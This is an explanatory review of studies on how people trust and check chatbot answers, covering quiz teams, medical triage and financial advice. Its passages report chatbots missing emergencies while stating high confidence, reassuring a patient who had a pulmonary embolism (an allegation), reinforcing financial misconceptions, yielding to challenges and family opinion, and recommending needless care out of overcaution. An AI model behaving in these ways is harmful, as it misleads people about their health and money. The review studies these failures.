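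Asking a second AI is an easy way to check the first, but it helps less when the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, and two wrong answers match one time in ten, then an answer they agree on is right about 96 percent of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match, so the figure drops to 69 percent. If the second AI makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the figure is 60 percent, the same as for one AI alone.

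In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied how people use agreement between AIs in two quiz tournaments. Twenty-three experienced trivia players formed nine teams, and each team picked two AI teammates per game from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, the players agreed on an answer among themselves. They then saw each AI's answer, with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer for points.

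The teams' first answers were right 42.8 percent of the time, and a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4 percent of the time. After discussion, the teams were right 81.7 percent of the time. Always picking the better of the two AI answers would have scored only 77.6 percent. By the standard of Schemmer and colleagues, the teams relied on the AI appropriately, which happened in few of the experiments described so far.

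The teams' remaining mistakes were mostly failures to accept help. They missed a right answer from an AI in 3.9 percent of opportunities, while wrong AI answers misled them in 1.7 percent of the cases when they had started out right. Both rates are low, and the second represents only about ten of 1,440 decisions, so the difference between them is less impressive than it seems. Still, these players were far harder to mislead than Shaw and Nave's participants, who by the rough estimate above lost more than half of the right answers they would otherwise have given. The quiz players knew the subject, had committed to an answer and had to persuade one another before changing it. They also saw two AIs that often disagreed.

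Agreement between the AIs had a large effect on whether teams changed their answers. When both AIs gave the right answer, teams switched to it 82 percent of the time, compared with an average of 68 percent. When the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45 percent of the time, even if one was right. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer of their own more than 10 percent of the time.

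When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and help was available from the other, teams failed to take the help 64.5 percent of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but the figure alone doesn't show that the teams reasoned badly. It covers only cases in which the team was wrong, so it excludes those in which an AI's agreement rightly encouraged a team to keep its answer. A team has good reason to be more confident in its answer if an AI reaches the same one independently. To show bias, the researchers would need to compare how much weight teams gave to agreement with how often agreement pointed to the right answer.

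The researchers also noted the reasons teams gave when revising their answers. Teams most often cited agreement between the AIs, in 54.8 percent of decisions, and were right every time they did. This seems inconsistent with the cases in which agreement misled teams, unless they gave other reasons for those decisions. Teams that relied on the confidence scores were right only 52.3 percent of the time.

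Several of the 16 AI systems probably shared some mistakes, because their builders used a small number of LLMs, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Many consumer products also rely on a small number of LLMs, so a person who asks two apps a medical question may unknowingly be asking the same model twice.

### How often people question a chatbot in practice

Experiments make people answer questions they didn't choose. To see how people respond to answers to their own questions, Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed two large collections of conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. They looked at 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a chatbot's checkable claim or recommendation. An LLM sorted the replies by whether the user checked the answer by asking for evidence or confirmation ("What is your source?"), challenged it by disputing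 it or offering a correction, or carried on without doing either.

Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7 percent of cases, but the true rate of checking could be higher or lower. The records don't show whether a user clicked on a link, searched the web or asked a friend, so someone who verified an answer elsewhere and then continued the conversation counts as having accepted it. The figure also leaves out people who ended the conversation after reading the answer. It could be too high because users who reply may be more engaged than those who don't, and because it includes weak checks such as asking "Are you sure?" A human reviewer confirmed about nine in ten of the replies that the LLM had labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the LLM missed.

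Users checked or challenged the chatbot much more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the most sceptical tenth had checks or challenges in over 70 percent of replies. These conversations were more common when users had started by asking for technical help (14.0 percent) or information (12.4 percent) than when they had started by asking for help with writing (5.2 percent). This fits the idea that people check when mistakes matter and are easy to notice, as when a computer fix fails. But users may have challenged the chatbot more in some conversations because it kept getting things wrong.

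This concentration of scrutiny resembles the all-or-nothing pattern in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but is much weaker. After adjusting for topic and other features, Biswas and Lin attribute about 18 percent of the variation in scrutiny to differences between conversations. Most of the variation was therefore within conversations, where users questioned some answers but not others. The records can't show whether users questioned the answers that needed checking.

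Many answers also made checking harder than necessary. About 32 percent appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a web address. The software that detected these appeals was often wrong, and adjusting for its errors lowers the first figure to about 21 percent. The released records may also have lost some of the sources that users originally saw. Even so, a user who reads "according to the agency's official notice" without a link has to find the notice before checking it, and the mention of an official source makes checking seem less necessary.

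### Making people stop and think

Software can also prompt people to think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, which they called cognitive forcing functions. People had to decide for themselves before seeing the machine's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it if they wanted it. In Biswas and Lin's summary, such functions may reduce overreliance but demand more effort.

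Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, tested three newer interventions designed for LLMs: a disclaimer about relying on the advice, highlighting of uncertain parts of the answer, and an implicit answer that readers had to work out from the text. In a randomised experiment, 400 people solved LSAT logic problems or estimated quantities from images. They answered each question alone, then answered again after seeing the LLM's advice with one of the interventions.

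The devices reduced overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some situations, people became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting the advice.

It is unsurprising that disclaimers brought no improvement. A warning on every answer can correct someone who thinks the chatbot is infallible, but, like a randomly placed hedge, it doesn't show which answers are wrong. It makes a mistake seem more likely by the same amount for the restaurant and the painkiller. Someone who sees the warning hundreds of times may also stop reading it. Highlighting could in principle do better because it can direct attention to particular claims, but only if the highlighted parts are more likely to be wrong than the rest.

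The experiment may understate how much a disclaimer or a highlight could help people at home. All participants had to answer before seeing any advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so the researchers measured only the additional effect of a disclaimer or a highlight. Someone who reads a chatbot's answer without first thinking about the question might benefit more.

Another drawback of these devices is the effort they require. A pause of 30 seconds before each of 100 answers adds up to 50 minutes. If the pauses prevent only one wasted trip to a restaurant, the user saves about as much time as they lose, and will probably turn the pauses off if the product allows it. Preventing one dangerous combination of medicines would be worth far more than the lost time. A chatbot that interrupted users only over questions as serious as the one about medicines would take up little of their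 time, but it would have to recognise those questions and give people an easy way to check the answer, such as a pharmacist's number.

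## Health advice: how reliable it is and how reliable people think it is

Some health questions, such as whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner, call for a yes or a no. People who ask a chatbot about symptoms must decide which symptoms to mention, interpret the reply and choose whether to see a doctor, so they can make the wrong decision even when the chatbot does well in tests. It therefore helps to distinguish how often the model is right when it has all the facts, how often a layperson using it decides correctly, and how often that person expects the advice to be right.

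Suppose a chatbot is right about 90 percent of cases that a doctor has written up in full. People who describe the same cases to it in their own words make the right decision 60 percent of the time, and they expect the chatbot to be right 80 percent of the time. Their trust is too low compared with the chatbot's 90 percent accuracy, but too high compared with the 60 percent they achieve when using it. The second comparison matters more to patients, but the first is much easier to make because it doesn't require recruiting them.

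### From the model's answer to the patient's decision

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the first two figures on the same cases in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), later published in *Nature Medicine*. In the study, 1,298 UK adults read medical scenarios from a set of ten and said which conditions might explain the symptoms and what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

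| | Models alone, on average | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People with a model did no better on either measure than the control group.

The largest drop, about 60 points, is in naming the condition. But patients mainly need to know what to do, and there the drop is only about 12 points because the models were not very good at it to begin with. Even if nothing had gone wrong in the conversations, people would have chosen the wrong course of action more than 40 percent of the time.

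Some conversations went wrong because people left out symptoms that the model needed. In others, the model mentioned the right condition among several, but the person did not pick it out. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) suggests that people worry about leaving out symptoms but don't know how to avoid it. Of the 15 people it describes using chatbots for health information, six were anxious about omitting something important. Four described symptoms as they would to a doctor.

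A reply can also contain good information without making clear what to do. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on seeking care, describes a reply to someone who feels dizzy. The person should next answer a question about the symptoms, but the question comes at the end, after much other advice.

The three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing facts. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out whether people also make better decisions. Most tests of current models do not involve patients.

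### Missed emergencies in 2026

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported how well it handled triage, or judging how urgently a patient needs care, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied details such as the patient's sex and race, which produced 960 replies. For each case, ChatGPT Health had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to an emergency department now.

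In the cases with a single correct answer, it was right 93 percent of the time when the patient should see a doctor within weeks and 77 percent when the patient should see one within two days. It was right only 35 percent of the time when the patient could stay at home, and 48 percent in emergencies. In the other emergencies, it recommended an appointment within 24 to 48 hours.

The 52 percent figure comes from 64 replies, 33 of which missed the emergency. All 64 were about either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood of someone who lacks insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health missed none of the emergencies in another 128 replies about textbook cases, such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. The 52 percent rate therefore doesn't apply to emergencies in general, though the asthma result is worrying if the doctors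 were right about how urgent the case was.

#### The same cases in other formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 60 cases. It varied how the patient described the problem and whether the model had to choose a letter or could answer in prose. The table shows how often the models' advice on the four emergency descriptions was not urgent enough.

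| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | letter, with the original test instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | prose | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | prose | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | letter | 20.8% |

When the questions were in the patients' wording and the answers were in prose, every miss was advice that the graders placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. But these replies typically told the patient to see someone that day, and to go to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. The four-point scale has no level for "today", so the graders had to put this advice in a less urgent category. A doctor who checked two of the replies considered them safe and also doubted that the asthma case was an emergency.

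Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that each format produced a new reply, so the models' advice may have changed along with the scoring. An earlier part of their work points the other way. On an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 prose replies and in none of the 25 where it had to choose a letter. Readers can learn little about how safe a chatbot is from a single percentage on a test like this unless they also know the format.

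The prose replies also left some of the assessment to the patient. In about 60 percent, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on information the model didn't have, such as a blood sugar reading, and 37 percent included at least one question for the patient. A doctor on the phone would do the same, but the plan is only safe if the patient takes the reading, understands it and acts on it. People in the Oxford trial went wrong at these kinds of steps.

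#### Caution and accuracy

Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) found that newer OpenAI models were not more accurate overall at judging how urgently someone needs care. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* tested 22 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, on 45 real cases that people had posted online. Each model was given each case ten times and chose between emergency care, a non-emergency visit and self-care. The best model, o1-mini from 2024, was right 74 percent of the time.

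This is a poor result, because 30 of the 45 cases needed a non-emergency visit, so a program that always recommended one would have scored 67 percent. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode made 217 errors in 450 replies, an accuracy of 52 percent, and all but one of those errors were too cautious. The set contains only two emergencies, so it mostly tests whether a model tells people to stay at home when self-care is enough. No model did so in more than 48 percent of those cases.

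Kopka and colleagues found that taking the least urgent of a model's ten answers raised accuracy by an average of 4 points. That rule would be dangerous in practice because it risks missing emergencies. This set contained almost no emergencies, so the rule mainly corrected needless visits, which were common.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable advice on urgency in 89 percent of replies to respiratory questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 82 percent and Grok 4.1 in 75 percent. In high-risk cases, their advice was not urgent enough in 8, 16 and 22 percent of replies respectively. People who base their trust in AI on experience with one of these chatbots could badly misjudge another.

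These tests supersede some older figures that are still cited. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review, cites a test of ChatGPT-4.0 in which only 31 percent of 94 answers to incomplete self-diagnosis questions satisfied both expert and lay judges. It also cites a 2026 comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough, in which average accuracy was 80 percent. The questions differ too much for the two results to measure progress, but the 31 percent figure no longer describes the chatbots people use.

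#### Warnings that users cannot learn from

A chatbot's stated confidence does not help users tell which emergencies it has underestimated. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6 percent of replies with a confidence rating, including all 23 replies that underestimated an emergency.

Safety messages can be just as uninformative. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a link to a suicide helpline. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 replies when he described only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when he added normal laboratory results. In further tests, the banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for patients who had. A user who has seen the banner before might reasonably, but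 wrongly, be reassured when it doesn't appear.

Other people's opinions of the symptoms can also affect the advice. When the case description said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, the recommended urgency in borderline cases changed 13 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent otherwise. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. Most stayed within what the doctors considered acceptable, so the effect is less dangerous than the missed asthma attacks. Still, a worried patient who asks a chatbot for a second opinion may get advice that is partly based on the family's opinion.

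### Good and bad answers look alike

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied what laypeople think of medical answers when they don't know who wrote them. They took 150 questions, with doctors' replies, from HealthTap, a website where patients ask physicians questions, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Based on four physicians' ratings, the researchers classed 56 percent of GPT-3's answers as high accuracy and 44 percent as low.

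In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with one answer to each. They judged whether each answer was valid and rated its other qualities from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the accurate AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers about the same as the doctors'. They were not reliably more willing to follow the advice from any one of these three groups of answers. In another experiment, people asked to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer were right about half the time, no better than chance.

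The comparison with doctors is weaker evidence of overtrust than it looks. Many of the HealthTap replies seem hastily typed, and physicians who did not know the source found no reliable difference in accuracy between them and GPT-3's answers. Physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower. The four who sorted GPT-3's answers knew the source, so they may have classed some decent answers as inaccurate. An answer could also be classed as low-accuracy without any physician calling it wrong, if one approved it and three said "maybe".

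People accepted 87 percent of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers and 95 percent of the rest. Since 44 percent of all its answers were low-accuracy, about 42 percent of the ones people accepted would have been too, so their judgment filtered out very few. If a newer model gave low-accuracy answers 10 percent of the time and people judged them in the same way, 9 percent of the answers they accepted would be low-accuracy, and people would be much safer only because the model had improved.

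Shekar and colleagues argue that their results apply to newer models because these still make mistakes. People may still be unable to spot the mistakes, but GPT-3's error rate is out of date. The participants were also imagining someone else's complaint, and the study did not record what they would have done about their own. In the British trial, three-quarters of people reported following GPT-4o's advice, which suggests that stated willingness to follow advice can lead to action, though the trial did not check whether the advice was medically right.

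According to a 2026 review, *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, experiments on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice about symptoms relied largely on what participants said they intended to do rather than on what they did.

### When correct advice sounds wrong

People who can't judge the medical accuracy of advice may go by whether it sounds right. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, compared how much this matters with how much it matters who gives the advice. In July 2025 they showed 1,502 US adults fictional conversations in which someone asked for health advice. Each group saw the same advice from a different adviser, either a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

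One conversation was about whether to eat eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, and another was about whether to go to an emergency room with chest discomfort. Some participants read advice that most people would expect, such as cutting saturated fat or going to the emergency room at once. Others read accurate but surprising advice, which recommended full-fat dairy with fewer carbohydrates, or treatment for acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

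Participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice 3.53 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's and 3.13 for the AI nurse's. They rated expected advice 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12, so whether the advice was expected mattered about as much as who gave it. It mattered more than the source when participants rated, on a four-point scale, whether the patient should follow the advice. Expected advice scored 0.28 higher than surprising advice, while the nurse's advice scored about 0.15 higher than the AIs'.

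Surprising advice lost more credibility when it was about chest pain (0.48 points) than when it was about eggs (0.20). Landrum and colleagues suggest that people rely more on gut feeling when the stakes are high. Another possible explanation is that the expected advice about chest pain was also the cautious advice. A layperson who can't tell which advice is right has good reason to prefer the hospital, since an unnecessary visit wastes an evening but someone who wrongly takes an antacid instead may die. The study included only one high-risk conversation, so it can't separate distrust of surprising advice from sensible caution.

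Both versions of the advice were accurate, so the experiment did not test whether people can recognise mistakes. Landrum makes this point in a PsyPost interview (Dolan, 2026, *People trust human nurses more than AI*). The researchers also excluded participants who could not correctly name the adviser, which probably overstates how much the source would matter to a distracted reader at home.

People who doubted that they needed doctors saw the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Landrum describes this finding as exploratory and is trying to replicate it. If it holds, the people most willing to accept an AI's medical advice could include those least likely to check it with a professional.

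#### Why plausibility misleads

Plausibility is a better guide to whether advice is right when people's existing beliefs about the subject are accurate. Suppose that on everyday questions, right advice sounds plausible 90 percent of the time and wrong advice 45 percent. Sounding plausible then doubles the odds that the advice is right, whatever the chatbot's error rate. On a subject that most people are mistaken about, right advice might sound plausible only 30 percent of the time and wrong advice 60 percent. Plausible advice is then less likely to be right than advice that sounds implausible, and people who rely on plausibility can't tell that it has become misleading.

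Good advice is also most useful on such subjects. Even accurate advice changes nothing if it confirms what someone was already going to do. A patient therefore gains from a chatbot only when it corrects them, and a correction usually sounds at least a little wrong.

Many doctors in India prescribe antibiotics for viral infections, even though antibiotics don't work against viruses, so patients have learned to expect them. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, showed 100 adults in Bangalore pairs of chatbot conversations about a cold, a toddler's diarrhoea and a tension headache. Both chatbots made the correct diagnosis, but one followed medical guidelines and the other recommended the antibiotic, antidiarrhoeal drug or injection that patients were used to. Most participants preferred the chatbot that recommended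 the familiar treatment.

The researchers then showed another 100 people the same unnecessary treatments alongside guideline advice with a sentence or two of context. For the cold, the added context was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and a cold isn't one. Preferences shifted towards the guideline advice among people both with and without a university education.

The added text worked by answering the objection that people were likely to have. A chatbot could presumably defend a mistake in the same way, but developers have good reason to explain correct advice that they know will surprise people. All the participants worked or studied on one campus and judged made-up patients, so it is uncertain how many would skip antibiotics for their own cold.

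The opposite danger is advice that sounds right because it is what the patient hopes to hear. In *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, Yarza Navarro-Schär describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs that put him in intensive care in July 2025. The pastor alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly described his symptoms as harmless and supported his decision to stay at home while people around him urged him to go to hospital. These are allegations, and one case can't show how common such advice is. People preferred the cautious answer for a fictional patient with chest pain, but this case suggests that they don't always.

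### Patients who consult AI before seeing a doctor

The best evidence of what patients do with AI advice comes from a large public hospital in China. For *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits, in which they offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients before their appointments. They used the hospital's records to see what patients did, rather than asking patients what they intended to do.

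The chatbot attached warnings to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5 percent of its mentions of them. In line with this advice, being offered the chatbot reduced the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share who had tests by 2.7 points, from 23 percent.

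Only 17 percent of those offered the chatbot used it. If the offer affected only those users, the effect on them was about six times the average across everyone offered it, with prescriptions falling by 27 points and tests rising by 16. The changes occurred mainly with doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views.

People in the Bangalore study turned down a chatbot that advised against antibiotics, but they had to choose between two treatments on their own. The patients in China could repeat the chatbot's warning to a doctor, who might have prescribed the drug partly because patients usually want it. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

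It is hard to say whether they were better off. Antibiotics are overused in China, as in India, and patients offered the chatbot were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, though that difference may be due to chance. Some of them may have missed a medicine they needed or had an unnecessary test. Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to developers' fear of being sued over a drug recommendation, since an unnecessary blood test is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. But an adviser that can't examine the patient would also be expected to doubt the need for drugs, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

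Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visits and said they were less likely to follow the doctor's advice. Their doctors found them easier to talk to and better at describing symptoms. The surveys were small, and the records show no clear change in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. Patients may have been less satisfied because the chatbot made them distrust good doctors, or because it helped them notice poor ones.

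A chatbot can also help patients prepare for an appointment without recommending any treatment. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults on Google's health app either a plain chatbot or one of two versions designed for this purpose. More of those who used the preparation versions said they felt ready and knew what to ask. They reported this right after the conversation, before they could find out at the appointment whether they were right. Everyone had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether AI is better than a handwritten list.

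### People who have no doctor to ask

Both of these experiments involved people who could see a doctor. The case for health chatbots is strongest for people who can't, such as the fifth of AI health users who told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they used AI. For them, a chatbot that is right 75 percent of the time may be much better than guessing, even if a doctor would do better.

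The evidence on whether a chatbot is better than nothing is mostly indirect. In the Oxford trial, the control group had no doctor to consult either, only the sources they would use at home, and they did as well as people with a chatbot. This counts against the chatbot being better than nothing, at least for 2024 models and people who have a search engine. It is weaker evidence about people who read poorly or whose language has few good medical websites, and who could ask a chatbot to explain things more simply.

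Current models could help such people more, since they recognise textbook emergencies reliably and could persuade someone who is worried about the bill to go to hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that mentioning a lack of insurance or transport had no measurable effect on how urgently ChatGPT Health told patients to seek care. This is reassuring if the concern is that it would play down poor patients' symptoms, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

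But the caution that protects insured patients is more expensive for uninsured ones. In Kopka's test, even the model that was best at recognising minor complaints told patients to seek care in about half the cases that would have cleared up at home. An insured patient who follows that advice wastes an afternoon, but an uninsured one may spend a week's wages on the visit, or ignore the advice, and then have less reason to listen when the same chatbot recommends a doctor for something serious.

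## Advice on money and legal problems

Someone saving for retirement may wait 30 years to find out whether the advice they followed was good, whereas a patient whose symptoms get worse will soon have some reason to doubt a diagnosis or treatment. Economists call financial advice a credence good, meaning that buyers often can't judge its quality even after using it. For example, a mistake in tax advice may go unnoticed until an audit, as Currency News' *AI financial advice* points out. A tenant who gives in to a landlord on a chatbot's advice never learns what a court would have decided.

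Luck makes financial advice harder to judge by its results. Suppose one fund earns 1 percentage point a year more than another on average, but the yearly difference has a standard deviation of 10 points. If the years are independent and the differences follow a bell curve, the better fund will be ahead after ten years only 62 percent of the time, so good advice to choose it will look bad nearly 40 percent of the time. It would take about 270 years for the better fund to have a 95 percent chance of being ahead.

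The quality of the advice also depends on what the client mentions. A chatbot that gave one person good advice may give a friend bad advice on the same question because the friend left something out.

### The missing fact

Suppose a couple needs a £200,000 mortgage and can fix the rate at 4 percent for five years or 4.5 percent for two. For simplicity, assume they pay only interest, and that when the two-year deal ends they can stay at 4.5 percent and leave without charge. Leaving the five-year deal early costs 3 percent of the loan. The couple asks a chatbot which deal is cheaper, and it recommends the five-year one.

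| | Five-year deal | Two-year deal, then 4.5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| They stay for five years | £40,000 | £45,000 |
| They sell after three years | £24,000 interest + £6,000 charge = £30,000 | £27,000 |

If most borrowers stay in their homes, the chatbot's answer is right for most of them and saves them £5,000. But this couple forgot to mention that they expect to move in three years, and following the advice would cost them £3,000. They would find no mistake in the chatbot's sums, because the sums are correct for someone who stays.

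The chatbot only had to ask about their plans, or say that its answer assumed they would stay. It didn't need to know for certain whether they would move. If the chance of a sale after three years is p, the five-year deal is cheaper on average when 5,000 × (1 − p) is more than 3,000 × p, that is, when p is below 62.5 percent. Their reply might have led it to ask whether they could take the mortgage with them to a new home, which some lenders allow and which would avoid the charge.

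WLRN's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* reports that Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, asked a chatbot how to structure her firm now that her husband was joining it. It confidently recommended an S corporation, a type of business with some tax advantages. After she questioned it and gave it more information, it recommended a limited liability company instead. Harrison thought the first answer was wrong and said she could have been misled without her background knowledge. Chatbots also tend to change their answers when users challenge them, so the change doesn't by itself show that the second answer is better.

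People may tell a chatbot some things they would hide from a human adviser. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So, Abigail Sussman and Fiona Yang in which participants rated human advisers as more competent than AI, but were less willing to give a financial adviser information when their problem came from frivolous spending than when it came from a medical emergency. A chatbot could give better advice in such cases because people tell it about the spending. This wouldn't have helped the mortgage couple, who weren't embarrassed about moving but didn't realise that it mattered.

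### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated long-term results instead of waiting for them. They asked 1,000 US adults to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend over the next year and one asking how to invest their savings. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only about a third included a dollar amount.

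The researchers then simulated the lives of 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings and retire at 65. For each year, they picked messages from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the respondent's details with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 replied in 200 words or fewer, and a second model converted the reply into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then added random pay changes, job losses and investment returns, based on US data, before moving to the next year.

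A third of the real respondents owned no shares, while nearly all the simulated people came to own them, mostly through diversified funds. The simulated people also held a larger proportion of their wealth in shares, by up to 40 percentage points. More than a fifth of real respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but nearly all the simulated people had more than that by the age of 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

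These gains assume that people do exactly what the model recommends every year of their lives. The simulated people also couldn't borrow, and the researchers left out decisions about housing and insurance. When they applied the advice once to the respondents' actual finances, the proportion who owned shares rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Choukhmane and colleagues stress that they estimated the effect of following the advice, not of receiving it.

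Larger savings also don't necessarily make someone better off, because they had to spend less to build them up. The researchers calculated how much a person would have to care about the future for GPT-5.2's advice to make sense. Economists usually assume that people give next year's well-being slightly less weight than this year's, but the advice implied 3.4 percent more. At that rate, well-being 30 years from now counts 2.7 times as much as well-being today (1.034³⁰). In retirement, over 98 percent of the withdrawals it recommended were 4 percent of savings or less. This limit is a common rule of thumb, but it was too cautious by the standards of the researchers' economic model. They suggest that a high savings target could be sensible if people usually fall short of it. It would then suit people who partly follow the advice better than those who follow it exactly.

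The advice was weakest when circumstances changed. After a job loss, income fell by about half and GPT-5.2 recommended cutting spending by a similar proportion, even when people had enough savings to cut less. In the economic model, spending barely fell. GPT-5.2 also seldom recommended rebalancing, which means selling some of the investments that have grown most to restore the intended mix. The proportion of wealth in shares therefore rose and fell almost exactly as the market moved it.

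These two weaknesses remained almost unchanged when the researchers added each person's age, income, wealth and investments to the messages, so missing facts do not explain them. The researchers also wrote a structured prompt that set out assumptions about returns and taxes and told the model to act as a professional trained in lifetime planning. With this prompt, the cuts after a job loss were smaller and shorter, but the model still didn't rebalance.

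#### Different advice for men and women

Simulated people who received advice based on women's messages had $60,000 (4.1 percent) less at age 60 than those whose advice was based on men's, mainly because the model advised the first group to put about 3 percentage points less of their wealth into shares.

To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's gender. In a single year, a woman's message with the female label led to 1.5 points less in diversified shares than a man's message with the male label. Differences in what men and women wrote accounted for 0.96 points of this gap, and the label for the other 0.54. The effect of what they wrote may be reasonable, since women wrote more often about debt and safe deposits and may have wanted safer advice, but the label gives no information about what the person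 wants.

Chance affects any one answer more than gender does. When the researchers sent the same messages five times, the recommended proportion in shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Peat (2026) reports in *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* that a University of Georgia study also found chatbots' financial advice inconsistent. However, random differences tend to cancel out over many years, while a label shifts the advice in the same direction each time.

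The gap was larger between people who had used AI for financial guidance and people who had not. Messages from those who had not led to $100,000 (5.7 percent) less wealth at 60, mostly because the model advised them to save less.

### Changing people's minds about money

Some people who ask for financial advice already hold false beliefs, such as that a fund's past performance reliably predicts its future performance. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, tested whether a chatbot could correct such beliefs. They gave GPT-4o arguments from finance professors and instructed it to change people's minds. Participants rated from −100 to 100 how much they agreed with ten common misconceptions about predicting markets, spreading risk and the cost of financial products, then discussed with the chatbot the one they believed most strongly.

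In the first experiment, with 239 people, agreement with the misconception fell by about 30 points more than agreement with a neutral statement they also discussed. The change remained ten days later among those who returned. On average, people ended up near zero, so they had become unsure of the misconception without rejecting it.

The second experiment, with 721 people, compared the corrective chatbot with one that only discussed the belief. The corrective chatbot reduced agreement with the misconception by 49 points more than an unrelated task did, while the other made no measurable difference on average. But 27.6 percent of those who used the second chatbot became at least 5 points more convinced of the misconception, compared with 10.8 percent after the unrelated task. GPT-4o may have reinforced the belief for some of them, since it sometimes agreed with the misconceptions when the researchers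 had it rate them.

Ross and colleagues conclude that a chatbot must be designed to correct people. But their corrective chatbot was also the only one of the two that held a conversation of several turns. The researchers excluded 24 percent of its users, partly for sending too few relevant messages, but only 1 percent of the other chatbot's users. The corrective chatbot's remaining users may have been more open to persuasion.

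People who knew less about finance found the chatbot more convincing and likeable, and those who rated it as more credible changed their minds more. Participants rated the chatbot after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised their ratings. In a third experiment, participants given arguments below their level of financial knowledge thought the chatbot less competent and changed their minds much less than those given arguments at their level. Arguments above their level worked about as well as matched ones, perhaps because complexity made the chatbot seem expert. If so, complexity could also help a chatbot persuade people of false claims, as the LLMs in Jones and colleagues' experiments did.

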